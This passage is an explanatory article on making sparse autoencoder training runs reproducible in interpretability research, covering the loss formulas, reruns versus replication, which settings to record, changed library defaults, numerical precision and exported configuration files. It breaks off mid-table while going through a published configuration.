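# Making machine-learning training runs reproducible: exported configurations, templates and parameter sweeps in interpretability research

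## What a training run consists of, and what it means to reproduce one

Training sets a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. A program starts with random weights. It measures how far the network's output on some examples is from the desired output, then changes each weight slightly to reduce the error, and it repeats these two steps thousands or millions of times. A training run is the whole process carried out once, from the random starting weights to the finished network and the measurements researchers make on it. Reproducing a run means repeating the process and checking whether it gives the same result.

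Attempts to reproduce a training run often fail. Afzaal, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training*, trace the failures to missing documentation, differences between software environments, and hardware that does not always carry out the same calculation in the same way. A run depends on dozens of settings, and a published paper usually states only some of them. The problem is worse than usual for the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool from interpretability research, the field that tries to work out what a trained model computes internally.

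### The sparse autoencoder

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens. At each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers, its activations. Each number is the activation of one neuron, and most neurons do not stand for a single concept, which makes the model much harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper proposes that this happens because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, giving each concept its own direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to recover those directions.

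An SAE is a small network with two halves. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be one activation vector with $n$ elements, and let the SAE have $m$ hidden units, usually many more than $n$. The encoder computes

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the decoder then tries to rebuild the input:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

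A hidden unit together with its column of $W_d$, which is its direction in activation space, makes up a feature. The number $f_i$ gives the strength with which feature $i$ fires on this token. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ times the summed feature activations. It pushes most activations to zero, so that a handful of features account for any one token. A larger $\lambda$ lowers L0, the average number of features active on one token, but generally worsens the reconstruction.

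*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that an SAE could reduce the sparsity penalty by shrinking all its activations and lengthening its decoder columns to match, without changing the reconstruction or the number of active features. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by holding every decoder column to length one. They print the squared error as a sum over the elements of the vector, as above, but add in a note that they take the mean. Their vectors have 512 elements, so someone who coded the formula as printed would need a sparsity coefficient 512 times as large to get the same balance between reconstruction and sparsity.

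Two later designs replace the L1 penalty. The TopK SAE, from *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and zeroes the rest, so the researcher sets L0 directly. The JumpReLU SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues learns a threshold for each feature, zeroes anything below it, and penalises L0.

### A run from start to finish

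Bricken and colleagues describe their procedure in unusual detail, and it shows the usual order of events.

The team first trained a one-layer language model on 100 billion tokens of text. They then ran it on 40 million passages and collected its activations at 250 tokens from each, which gave 10 billion vectors for training the SAE. They shuffled these so that each batch mixed many passages. The program then set the SAE's initial weights at random, using a standard method from the PyTorch software library.

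In each training step that followed, the program took a batch of 8,192 vectors, computed the loss, and passed the gradient (the direction in which each weight should move) to an optimiser called Adam, which updated the weights. The learning rate sets the size of these updates.

Some runs also follow a schedule, a plan for changing settings as training proceeds. Bricken and colleagues tried lowering the learning rate over time and saw no further gain. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, however, they looked for features that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps and reset them to fit inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

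Training stopped after one million steps, which used a little over 8 billion vectors, none of them twice. Researchers can also set a rule for when to stop. In some of their experiments, Gao and colleagues trained until the loss had nearly stopped improving, so the number of tokens depended on the run instead of being set in advance.

Measurement comes last and has its own settings: which text to test on, how many tokens to count over, and how rarely a feature must fire to count as dead.

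### The vocabulary of settings, in one small example

SAELens is an open-source library for training SAEs. Its tutorial, SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, contains a run small enough to lay out in full.

| Part of the run | Setting | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Source of activations | One layer of a tiny language model, reading simple stories |
| Data | Batch size | 4,096 tokens |
| Network | Size | 1,024 inputs, 16,384 features |
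| Randomness | Seed | 42 |
| Loss | Sparsity coefficient | 5 |
| Optimiser | Learning rate | 0.00005 |
| Schedule | Learning-rate warmup | None |
| Schedule | Sparsity warmup | First 1,500 steps |
| Schedule | Learning-rate decay | Last 6,000 steps |
| Stopping point | Length | 30,000 steps, about 123 million tokens |
| Measurement | Evaluation | Every 600 steps |

The configuration of a run is the full set of values that determine it: data, model, optimiser, schedules, seeds, software and measurement rules. The table omits many of them. For example, Adam has two further constants that control how much weight it gives to past gradients. The tutorial's code does not set them, so the library uses defaults, the values a program uses when the user supplies none. A resolved configuration lists every value the program actually used, including defaults and computed values.

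The seed is the number that starts the random number generators for initial weights, data order and sampling. With the same seed, the same software draws the same numbers.

Warmup can mean two things. Learning-rate warmup raises the optimiser's step size from a low value to its full value early in training, and this example has none. Sparsity warmup raises the sparsity coefficient from zero to its final value. In the example, the coefficient rises linearly, reaching 1 at step 300 and 5 at step 1,500. Many runs use both kinds. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, use 1,000 steps of learning-rate warmup and 5,000 steps of sparsity warmup. If a paper reported only "1,000 warmup steps", readers couldn't tell which kind it meant.

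SAELens recommends sparsity warmup to avoid dead features. A feature is dead if it never fires, or fires less often than a set threshold, during an observation window of a set number of tokens or steps. Gao and colleagues use a window of 10 million tokens, though other groups count differently. An older version of the SAELens tutorial *Training SAEs* set the window to 1,000 and the threshold to 0.0001, with a comment noting that these values would affect training only if the run revived dead features, which it did not. The current example omits both lines, so someone working from it would have to look elsewhere to learn what the library counts as dead.

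A template is a saved configuration meant for reuse, with some fields fixed and others left open. The SAELens tutorial recommends a loose version of this to newcomers, which is to copy values from the configuration file stored beside a published SAE as a starting point. A parameter sweep is a set of runs in which chosen settings vary while the rest stay fixed. For their ReLU SAEs, Ghosh and colleagues combined six sparsity coefficients with two SAE sizes, for a total of twelve runs on the same activations.

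### Rerun, retraining, replication

People use "reproduce" to mean at least three things. A rerun uses the same code, configuration and seed. Retraining keeps the configuration but changes the seed. A replication tests the same claim with an independent implementation or in a new setting.

A rerun mostly tests whether the original run was fully recorded. If the numbers differ, something that mattered is missing from the configuration or differs in the machine. A rerun reveals little about whether the finding is true. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) notes that the same code on the same data will tend to repeat a result even when an error or bias in either has made it wrong. In *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, Gundersen (2020) argues that if a second team runs the same program on the same hardware, someone else has merely pushed the button, and the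 exercise has "little if any value". That seems too harsh for SAE research, where reproductions often fail because the configuration is incomplete, and a rerun is the easiest way to find out. But a successful rerun is only a starting point for retraining and replication, and can't replace either.

Retraining tests whether a result depended on one lucky seed. Replication is a more demanding test. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) describes it as a different team writing its own code, perhaps with different data, and getting qualitatively similar results. Bricken and colleagues' paper includes a replication by Neel Nanda, an outside interpretability researcher. He wrote his own training code, trained an SAE on a different one-layer model, and found that a significant fraction of the SAE's features were interpretable, as Bricken and colleagues had claimed.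 Other details differed. More than half of Nanda's features belonged to a cluster that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and he found no dead features.

Official definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" vary, and some contradict each other. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes much of computer science, awards badges to papers whose results other people have checked. According to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), "reproduced" means that an independent group got the result using the authors' own code and data, and "replicated" means that the group developed everything itself. The two words had the opposite meanings until May 2020, when ACM swapped them to match other sciences. ACM did not change the badges on earlier papers, so the same word means different things on a paper from 2019 and one from 2021.

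The confusion extends beyond ACM. Gundersen's survey of definitions includes one from Chris Drummond in 2009: "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them." This is nearly the reverse of ACM's current usage. Gundersen drops the distinction and uses one word for both. After ACM swapped its terms, *Stability is Stable* (2023) renamed a mathematical property of algorithms from "reproducibility" to "replicability". The property concerns a second group running the same algorithm on a new sample of data with the same random numbers, which is neither a rerun nor a retraining.

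ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* adds the term "repeatability" for when researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. None of ACM's terms refers specifically to retraining, because the scheme classifies checks by who did the work and whose materials they used, and changing the seed affects neither.

### How close the second result has to be

Any of these exercises also needs a standard for how closely the results must match. The strictest standard is identical numbers. A looser one is similar metrics, such as a reconstruction error within a stated margin, and the loosest is the same conclusion.

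They follow, roughly, three degrees that Gundersen distinguishes. An experiment is outcome reproducible if the second attempt produces the same output. It is analysis reproducible if the outputs differ but the same analysis still leads to the same interpretation, and interpretation reproducible if both output and analysis differ and the conclusion stands anyway. On his account a result can count as reproduced even though none of the numbers match. (Asking for similar metrics is a little stricter than his middle degree, which sets no margin.)

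Only a rerun has a fair chance of producing identical numbers, and even a rerun may not. Graphics processors perform many additions in parallel and round as they go, so, as Afzaal and colleagues note, runs on different hardware can diverge. They describe a less strict practice for deep learning in general, in which researchers run both the original and the reproduction several times and check whether the spreads of results overlap substantially. Under the badge rules for computer-systems research in sysartifacts' *Available Badges*, reviewers' results must fall within an "allowed tolerance" and be consistent with the paper's main claims.

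Bricken and colleagues reproduced a result by the loosest standard but not the strictest. One of their SAEs has a feature that fires on Arabic script. To check whether the feature was specific to that run, they trained a second language model with different random seeds, and then a second SAE on that model's activations, keeping all other settings the same. The second SAE also has an Arabic feature. The two features' activations on the same text have a correlation of 0.91, so they are very similar but not identical.

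The team also compared how much each feature raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. The correlation between these effects is only 0.23. Both features raise the scores of tokens in Arabic script. The correlation is dominated by the many other tokens, on which the two features have small and differing effects.

So the finding that such a model has a feature for Arabic script was reproduced, although the numbers were not identical. Whether the metrics are "similar" depends on which one the checker picks, so it helps to name the metric and the margin beforehand. The Arabic feature is also a favourable case, since the typical feature in the first SAE had an activation correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the second.

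### Why interpretability is exposed

In most of machine learning, people train a model for its predictions, so few mind if two equally accurate image classifiers have different weights. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE's features are "the important artifact of training", and the reconstructions are only a means of getting them. An interpretability paper typically claims that a model has a feature for some concept, or that certain features produce some behaviour. Those claims are about the inside of the SAE, which is the part that retraining changes most.

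Feature number 2,000 in a retrained SAE doesn't correspond to number 2,000 in the old one, because the order of the hidden units is arbitrary. Researchers therefore have to match features between the two SAEs, usually by pairing those whose directions are most similar. Many features have no good match. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that two SAEs that differed only in their seed shared 42% of their features. In a different setup, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a feature reappeared in about three quarters of retrained SAEs on average.

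This may not be visible in the usual metrics. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on a small share of the normal data and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference's, but in one common design only 2.2% of features closely matched a reference feature in both encoder and decoder. With 50 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference's, but still only 28.9% of that design's features matched.

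A looser test, which requires only that encoder and decoder point to the same partner, gives 67% at 5 million tokens, but this overstates the agreement. In one such pair, from another SAE in the same study, the feature in the small-data SAE responded to medical vocabulary and its supposed partner to mathematical expressions and code. These experiments change the amount of data, so they are not pure retrainings, but they show that two SAEs can match in reconstruction while most of their features differ.

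Retraining an SAE can much more easily refute a claim that a model has no feature of some kind than a claim that it has one. A single retraining can find a feature that was reported absent, but if a retrained SAE lacks a reported feature, such as one for Arabic script, the second run may have missed it. Some researchers have hoped to list every feature in a model and so check safety properties, such as that it will never lie. Paulo and Belrose observe that this hope seems to presuppose one correct list for an SAE to find. Many of the features that only one of their SAEs contained were interpretable, so any single run probably leaves some out.

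## Recording every setting that can change the result

A setting belongs in the record if changing it could change the features an SAE learns or the numbers researchers report about them. Such settings include the learning rate and the sparsity coefficient and, less obviously, the text given to the language model, the form in which its activations are passed to the SAE, and the machine that runs the computation.

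| Group | What to record | How it can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Language model, its exact version, and the layer | They determine the activations the SAE learns to rebuild |
| Input | Dataset, its revision, and the tokenisation | Other text, or the same text cut into other tokens, produces other activations |
| Input | Context length, and any token positions left out | A token's activations depend on the text before it |
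| Input | Scaling and centring of activations | They change the strength of a given sparsity coefficient |
| Input | Shuffling buffer: its size, and the rule for drawing from it | A small buffer fills each batch with tokens from a few passages |
| Network | Type of SAE, width and sparsity settings | They limit how many features the SAE can learn, and how many it uses at once |
| Network | Initial weights, biases and thresholds | Training from another starting point can end in other features |
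| Training | Optimiser, with all its constants | It turns each gradient into a change in the weights |
| Training | Learning rate and every schedule | They set the size of the updates at each stage |
| Training | Batch size | It sets how many tokens each step uses |
| Training | Token budget | Rare features may need many tokens to form |
| Training | Seeds | They fix the random starting weights and the order of the data |
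| Machine | Numerical precision | Rounding can erase small updates |
| Machine | Code commit (the identifier of one exact version of the code) | Repositories change after publication |
| Machine | Package versions | Libraries change their defaults |
| Machine | Hardware | Processors round differently, and some software runs only on some of them |
| Measurement | Test text, metrics and counting rules | One SAE can get different scores under different rules |

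### What reaches the SAE

A dataset's name does not fully specify the data used in a run. SAELens lists four pre-tokenised copies of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, each made with a different model's tokeniser and with context lengths ranging from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. Whoever prepares a copy also decides whether to shuffle the text and which special tokens mark the start of a sequence or the boundary between documents. The owner can later replace the files without changing the name, so the record needs to include the dataset's revision as well.

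The software that loads the language model can also change its activations. SAELens normally uses TransformerLens, an interpretability library, and advises users to turn off that library's `center_writing_weights` option in most cases. The option shifts some of the model's weights, which changes its internal activations but not its predictions.

Scaling looks like housekeeping, but it changes the meaning of the sparsity coefficient. Suppose a group multiplies every activation by $a$ before training an SAE with an L1 penalty. For an equally good reconstruction, the squared error grows by $a^2$ and the penalty only by $a$:

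$$\mathcal{L}' = a^2\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + a\,\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

To keep the old balance, the group would have to multiply $\lambda$ by $a$ as well. The same reported coefficient can therefore produce a different balance in two papers. Tools have also differed on whether to scale. Early documentation for saev, a library for training SAEs on image models, acknowledged that leading labs recommended scaling but told users to leave it off because the library's version had a bug.

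The rule for choosing activations affects the result even when the number of tokens stays the same. Ghosh and colleagues compared random choice with a rule that picks activations as far apart as possible. Random choice gave better reconstruction, but a language model could describe the features from the other rule more accurately in 79% of matched comparisons.

### How the SAE learns

For most types of SAE, the researcher sets a sparsity coefficient and finds out the L0 only by training. The record should include both, because L0 affects what the features mean. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that an SAE with too low an L0 mixes correlated features to improve its reconstruction. Too high an L0 also produces mixed features.

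A seed and a formula are enough to regenerate purely random starting weights, but some methods also use the data. In *Training SAEs*, Sam Stevens (2025) describes a method that makes each encoder direction by blending a real activation with random numbers. In Anthropic's version, the activation makes up 80% of the blend. To regenerate those weights, a reader would also need to know which activations the program picked. The record still needs to include the seed, since features vary from one seed to the next.

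Too small a token budget can produce a false finding, as too few training steps did in a toy experiment in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026). The network had 20 hidden units and 20 features to store, so a fully trained one should give every feature its own direction. In the setting where each feature appeared most rarely, about 82% of the features seemed to share directions after 1,500 steps, but none did after 8,000. Rare features appear in few batches, and the network hadn't finished learning them by step 1,500. Readers who saw only the first result would need to know the number of steps to suspect this.

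A link to a code repository is also not enough, because settings can differ between revisions. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents reproduce 1,029 results from 36 machine-learning papers. One case was the HELIX model, whose released code used a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of about 0.00063. An agent searched the repository and found another revision whose architecture matched the paper. That revision used a batch size of 8 and a learning rate of 0.000575. With those settings, the error on one task fell from 0.153 to 0.130, which the study counted as a match. A commit identifier in the paper would have made the search unnecessary.

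Wang and colleagues also measured how much a record of the software environment helps. For 12 of the papers, they gave agents repaired code with full instructions, then removed one part at a time. Removing the instructions for setting up the software environment lowered the success rate by 4.5 percentage points, nearly as much as the 5.2 points lost when the agents had to use the original code instead of the repaired version.

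### Anthropic's recipe of January 2025

Researchers often publish their settings as prose. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic gave one of the fullest examples in *Circuits Updates*, where they described how they train JumpReLU SAEs. They asked readers to treat the post like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, but it contains more detail than many formal papers. It gives the loss function with its constants, Adam's constants, the batch size, the limit on gradient size, the input scaling, and a starting value for every group of weights. It also gives reasons for several choices.

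Even so, the post originally gave the wrong range for the starting weights. The program should draw each decoder weight at random from between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of elements in an activation vector, but the original text had $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. For $n = 4096$, the correct limit is $1/64$, and the printed limit was $1/4096$, which is 64 times too small.

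In the recipe, the encoder starts as a scaled copy of the decoder, so the error would make the encoder's weights 64 times too small as well. The sparsity penalty depends on the length of each decoder column. With the wrong range, that length would be about 0.009 instead of about 0.58, so the penalty would also start far too weak. Training might recover, but the user would see no error message.

Conerly and colleagues corrected the formula and put a notice at the top of the post giving both versions, so anyone with an old copy can check it. People who had already copied the formula into their code won't see the notice unless they return to the post. Anyone who works from a web page should note the date or keep a copy.

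Other ambiguities remain in the corrected post:

- **Sparsity coefficient.** One paragraph puts it "around 10", and a later one calls 20 a reasonable default. (The coefficient rises steadily from zero over the whole run, so a final value of 20 would average 10, but the post doesn't offer this as an explanation.)
- **Starting threshold.** The post defines $t$ as the logarithm of the threshold and starts it at 0.1. Taken literally, the threshold is $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1. If 0.1 is the threshold itself, it is eleven times smaller. SAELens appears to take the second reading, since its example for this recipe sets the initial threshold to 0.1.
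- **An unused symbol.** The list of hyperparameters includes $w$, which appears in none of the formulas.
- **Length of training.** The number of steps depends on scaling laws that the post doesn't give. So does the learning rate, though for that there is a suggested default of 0.0002.

Prose descriptions of settings also change as people repeat them. Conerly and colleagues scale their inputs so that a given sparsity coefficient means the same thing for different models. Stevens repeats their sentence but replaces the coefficient with $k$, the number of active features in a TopK SAE. That reason for scaling doesn't apply to $k$, which is a count and means the same thing at any input scale.

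*Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that other researchers mostly ignored the method, partly because it came without code or benchmarks. The poster eventually tried it and added it to SAELens. It trained easily, whereas an earlier JumpReLU method had needed about 2 billion tokens. The written description was therefore enough for an expert willing to fill in the gaps, but few others seem to have tried.

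### Steps, tokens and fractions of a run

A schedule can use any of three units, and converting between steps and tokens requires the batch size:

$$\text{tokens} = \text{steps} \times \text{tokens per batch}$$

The SAELens example run uses 4,096 tokens per batch and lowers the learning rate over the last 6,000 of its 30,000 steps. If someone keeps the token budget but adopts Anthropic's batch size of 32,768, the whole run takes only 3,750 steps, which is shorter than the 6,000-step decay. If the record had specified the last 20% of training, the decay would take 750 steps and cover the same 25 million tokens. The drawback of recording a fraction is that doubling the token budget also doubles the length of the decay.

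Converting everything to tokens isn't enough either, because some parts of training update once per step. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients. With the common setting of 0.999, one of these averages covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, which is 4 million tokens at the smaller batch size and 33 million at the larger. The safest record includes steps, batch size and total tokens, so that readers can work out the rest and notice any inconsistencies.

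Batch size needs a definition too. One SAELens tutorial defines it both as the number of tokens in a training batch and as that number multiplied by the context length. The tutorial's calculations use the first definition. Under the second, each batch in the example run would contain about a million tokens, and the whole run would contain 31 billion.

A token count can refer to the tokens the language model processed or those the SAE trained on. In their smallest runs, Ghosh and colleagues kept only 1% of the activations the language model produced, so the two counts differ by a factor of 100.

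### Defaults that change between versions

Many values in a run come from the library, and its developers can change them. For example, SAELens version 6 changed the values of two JumpReLU settings.

One setting that can change the result is the bandwidth used to train a JumpReLU sparse autoencoder (SAE). A JumpReLU threshold is a hard cut-off, so moving it slightly usually has no effect on the output, and the optimiser gets no gradient. The usual workaround is to treat the cut-off as if it had a slope for activations very close to it. The bandwidth is the width of that zone. In a discussion under *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, the method's developers explained that with a bandwidth of 0.001 and a batch of 4,096, hardly any activations fall inside the zone, even for the most frequent features. Each threshold is therefore trained on very few examples.

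According to its migration guide, SAELens raised the default bandwidth from 0.001 to 0.05 to make these SAEs more responsive during training, and raised the default starting threshold from 0.001 to 0.01. Version 6 reorganised the configuration so thoroughly that users had to edit their old scripts. If an old script had never set the bandwidth, its user would get one fifty times as large, even after moving every setting to its new place.

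Recording the date of a run is a poor substitute for recording the library's version number, because several versions can come out within a week. According to the piwheels release list, *sae-lens* 5.11.0 came out on 12 July 2025 and 6.0.0 on 14 July, with three more releases by 18 July.

Defaults differ between libraries. Kempner Institute's *JumpSAE* defaults to a bandwidth of 0.001 and a differently shaped slope. It also spells the option "bandwith", so a search for the usual spelling would miss it. A TopK SAE keeps 50 features active by default in OpenMOSS's *Sparse Dictionary Models* and 100 in SAELens, so "We used a TopK SAE with default settings" could mean either.

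Changed defaults are a common problem in software. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of research on updates that break other people's programs, gives an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Version 0.22 changed the default of a setting called `gamma`, so programs that relied on the old value still ran but could give different results. Automated tests miss such changes unless they cover the affected behaviour. For a training run, the remedy is to save the resolved configuration and the package versions.

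### Numerical precision

Storing each number in 16 or 8 bits instead of 32 saves memory but rounds more coarsely. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, writing as chanind-goodfire, tested eleven combinations of precision on sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features, trained on 500 million tokens.

Lower precision did almost no harm in the weights and the main calculations, but it caused problems in the optimiser's state, the running averages that Adam keeps for every weight. The problems appeared on tokens at the start of a sequence, which the researcher had deliberately left out of training. In Gemma-2-2b, the main test model, these tokens have activations about 14 times as large as usual. The runs below used 16-bit weights and varied only the precision of the optimiser's state.

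| Optimiser state | Error on start-of-sequence tokens, relative to full precision |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.99 times |
| 16-bit | 1.2 times |
| 8-bit integers with stochastic rounding | 2.1 times |
| 8-bit integers | 23 times |
| 4-bit integers | 24 times |
| 8-bit floating point | 66 times |

Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the result is right on average, removed most of the damage. Recording only the bit count is not enough, because three of these recipes use 8 bits and their errors range from 2 to 66 times the baseline. The first two rows come from single runs and the others from three seeds each, but the gap between the groups is far too large for the difference in seeds to matter much.

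A standard benchmark, which tests whether a few SAE features are enough to classify text, did not reveal the problem with 8-bit integers. The score fell by 0.0027, less than the 0.0056 spread between full-precision runs with different seeds.

Precision can also change the sparsity of an SAE. With learned thresholds and the same data and sparsity coefficient, L0 was 17 in full precision, 70 with 8-bit optimiser state and 86 with stochastic rounding added. Rounding apparently erased the thresholds' updates because they were so small, though this explanation rests on one seed in a shorter run. The SAEs followed Anthropic's recipe, but with a sparsity coefficient of 0.625, which the researcher had calibrated separately. Anthropic suggests 20, which is 32 times as large and would have produced a very different SAE.

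These tests may also explain a problem described in the SAELens tutorial, which warns that SAEs often train badly in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and says the reason is unknown. chanind-goodfire found 16-bit weights harmless, but kept certain sensitive operations in 32 bits. Both groups could describe their runs as "bfloat16", so a useful record gives the precision of the weights, the calculations and the optimiser state separately, along with any exceptions.

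The Goodfire post has one of the better settings records in the field. Its appendix lists the layer, context length, omitted tokens, Adam's constants, seeds, GPU and the exact versions of four software packages, but the table leaves out the dataset revision and buffer size.

### How much of a reproduction depends on settings

A complete list of settings would still leave out most of what someone needs to reproduce a training run. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the conventional paper with an "agent-native research artifact", a structured folder that an AI agent can read and run. To decide what the folder should contain, they used PaperBench, a test in which AI agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers. Experts had broken each paper into small requirements that a grader can check one by one, and Liu and colleagues sorted 3,050 of these,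 from five papers, into ten categories.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| List of runs | 24.1% | Which method to run on which task, with ten seeds |
| Evaluation protocol | 18.5% | Compare directions at ten named layers, using 1,199 prompts |
| Hyperparameters | 17.2% | Learning rate, batch size, number of steps |
| Quantities to log | 10.4% | Save the attention pattern every 10,000 steps |
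| Interpretation of results | 8.6% | The new method should beat every baseline |
| Architecture | 5.8% | Three layers with 32, 64 and 64 channels |
| Equations | 4.5% | The exact loss function |
| Implementation tricks | 4.2% | Reset one network at the start of each task |
| Data preparation | 3.8% | 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems |
| Software and hardware | 2.9% | Exact model and simulator versions |

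The exact shares deserve little weight because one paper, on neural networks for physics equations, supplies about 1,273 of the 3,050 requirements, or 42%. Liu and colleagues describe all of these as entries in that paper's grid of runs, but the category for such entries holds only 24.1% of the total, or 735, so many of them must be in other categories. A different set of five papers could easily change the order of the categories.

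A separate analysis covered 8,921 requirements across 23 papers. A language model judged that the papers contained the information needed for 45.4% of the requirements. Missing hyperparameters were the most common gap, accounting for 26.2% of the total. So although settings are a modest part of what a reproducer needs, papers often omit them.

The number of requirements is also a poor measure of their importance. A missing learning-rate constant and a missing package version each count once, though the first may shift a result slightly and the second may stop the program from starting. Software and hardware come last in the table, yet in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, removing the setup instructions did almost as much damage as removing the repaired code.

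### The case against recording everything

A complete record may go unread because it is hard to follow. An SAE's resolved configuration lists the sparsity coefficient next to the logging frequency, and a newcomer can't tell which of the two affects the features. SAELens removed many options in version 6 because users found so many "confusing and daunting". That made the configuration easier to read, but it also moved some of the choices into the code. For instance, version 6 always uses one method for setting the initial decoder weights, so the version number is now the only record of that choice.

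It is better to keep the full record and put a short guide in front of it. In the format Liu and colleagues propose, each folder opens with a brief file that points to the rest, and the configuration files give a reason and a search range for every hyperparameter. Separate notes rate how sensitive the results are to particular choices. In their test on 23 papers, AI agents correctly answered 92.6% of questions about configuration and other fine detail from these folders, compared with 67.8% from the original papers and code. The agents processed about the same amount of text in both cases.

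Wang and colleagues found that removing only the written guide, which explains the settings and flags disagreements between paper and code, lowered the success rate from 93.0% to 89.2%. Both studies tested AI agents rather than people, who can lose patience with long files, so neither shows how well a person would cope.

A guide can't replace the full record, because it may be wrong about which settings matter. A guide based only on the standard benchmark in the Goodfire tests would have labelled 8-bit optimiser state "low sensitivity". Anyone who later noticed the errors on start-of-sequence tokens would have needed the full record to trace them to that setting.

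## Exporting the configuration and saving it as a template

Researchers who copy dozens of settings into a paper by hand make mistakes, so the program that trains the SAE should export the settings to a file. The file documents one run, and if it is complete, someone else can load it to start another. Users can also leave some fields open and save the file as a template.

### From settings to a file

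The program first needs to keep all its settings in one place, because a number typed directly into the training loop won't be exported. In Python this place is usually a configuration class, which lists named fields with a type for each, such as a whole number for the seed. If a user misspells a field's name, the class raises an error, whereas a plain dictionary accepts the misspelling and the run goes ahead with the default.

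Using a single configuration class for every type of SAE also causes problems. In older versions of SAELens, a TopK SAE's configuration had an `l1_coefficient` that had no effect. A JumpReLU SAE used the same field for a penalty that was not an L1 penalty, and the SAELens tutorial of the time called the name "technically a misnomer". Version 6 gives each type its own class, nested inside the main configuration, so a TopK configuration now has a $k$ and no sparsity coefficient.

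Next, the program fills in the defaults and works out the computed values. For instance, the SAELens tutorial's script sets sparsity warmup to 5% of the training steps. The file published with *sae_lens_final*, an SAE with the same training settings, lists the result, 1,500 steps. The script never sets `lr_end`, but the file lists it as 0.000005, a tenth of the learning rate. The name suggests a final learning rate, but a reader needs the code to tell whether the learning rate stops there or falls to zero over the last 6,000 steps.

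The program should write the configuration file before the first training step, in the folder that will hold the weights. OpenMOSS' training code does this with the SAE's own settings, so a run that crashes still leaves a record of them. Some values, such as a scaling factor measured from the activations, don't exist yet. The program can add these at the end, in a separate block, so that readers can distinguish them from the settings the researcher chose.

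The file also needs to record the code commit, the dataset revision and the package versions. The commit identifier is misleading if the code had uncommitted edits, which happens often in research. The program can check for such edits and either exit before training or save a copy of them. It should also replace labels whose meaning changes over time, such as "latest version", with the exact identifiers they referred to on the day of the run.

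SAELens can compute and store a language model's activations in advance, which saves time when someone trains many SAEs on the same data. These runs need two configuration files, one for the caching script and one for the training script, and users have to give any options the scripts share the same values in both. If the context lengths differ, the training file may list one that wasn't used to produce the activations.

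The last step is to load the file in a new process and confirm that it starts the same run. Comparing the loaded settings with the originals reveals values that were lost or changed in the conversion to text. Running both versions for a hundred steps and comparing the losses reveals many of the remaining differences, including different starting weights or a different first batch.

A hundred steps won't test the schedules, however. In the tutorial run, the sparsity coefficient has reached only 0.33 of an eventual 5 by step 100. The learning rate doesn't start to fall until step 24,000, so a file with the wrong decay length would pass. An easy fix is to have the program print the scheduled learning rate and sparsity coefficient for several later steps, and compare those as well.

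The test run should also start from scratch. Both SAELens and OpenMOSS's library can resume from a checkpoint, a snapshot of a partly trained SAE. OpenMOSS's checkpoints include the optimiser's state and the trainer's settings, so a test that resumes from one could succeed even if the exported file lacked those settings.

### A published file, field by field

YX-S-Z published the SAE *crate-1l-sae-16x* with a configuration of 23 fields, few enough to go through in full. The meanings below are inferred from the field names and the arithmetic between the fields' values.

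| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `seed` | 49 | Starts the random number generators |
| `model_name`, `layer`, `site` | crate-1l, 0, post | Where the activations come from |
| `act_name` | blocks.0.mlp.hook_post | The same place, in the form the software uses |
| `act_size` | 512 | Elements in each activation vector, fixed by the model |
| `seq_len` | 128 | Context length |
| `num_tokens` | 2,000,000,000 | Token budget |
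| `batch_size` | 4,096 | Tokens per step, so about 488,000 steps |
| `model_batch_size` | 512 | Passages the language model reads at once |
| `buffer_mult` | 384 | Batches held in the shuffling buffer |
| `buffer_size` | 1,572,864 | Computed: 384 × 4,096 tokens |
| `buffer_batches` | 12,288 | Computed: the buffer's size in passages of 128 tokens |
| `dict_mult` | 32 | Features per input element |
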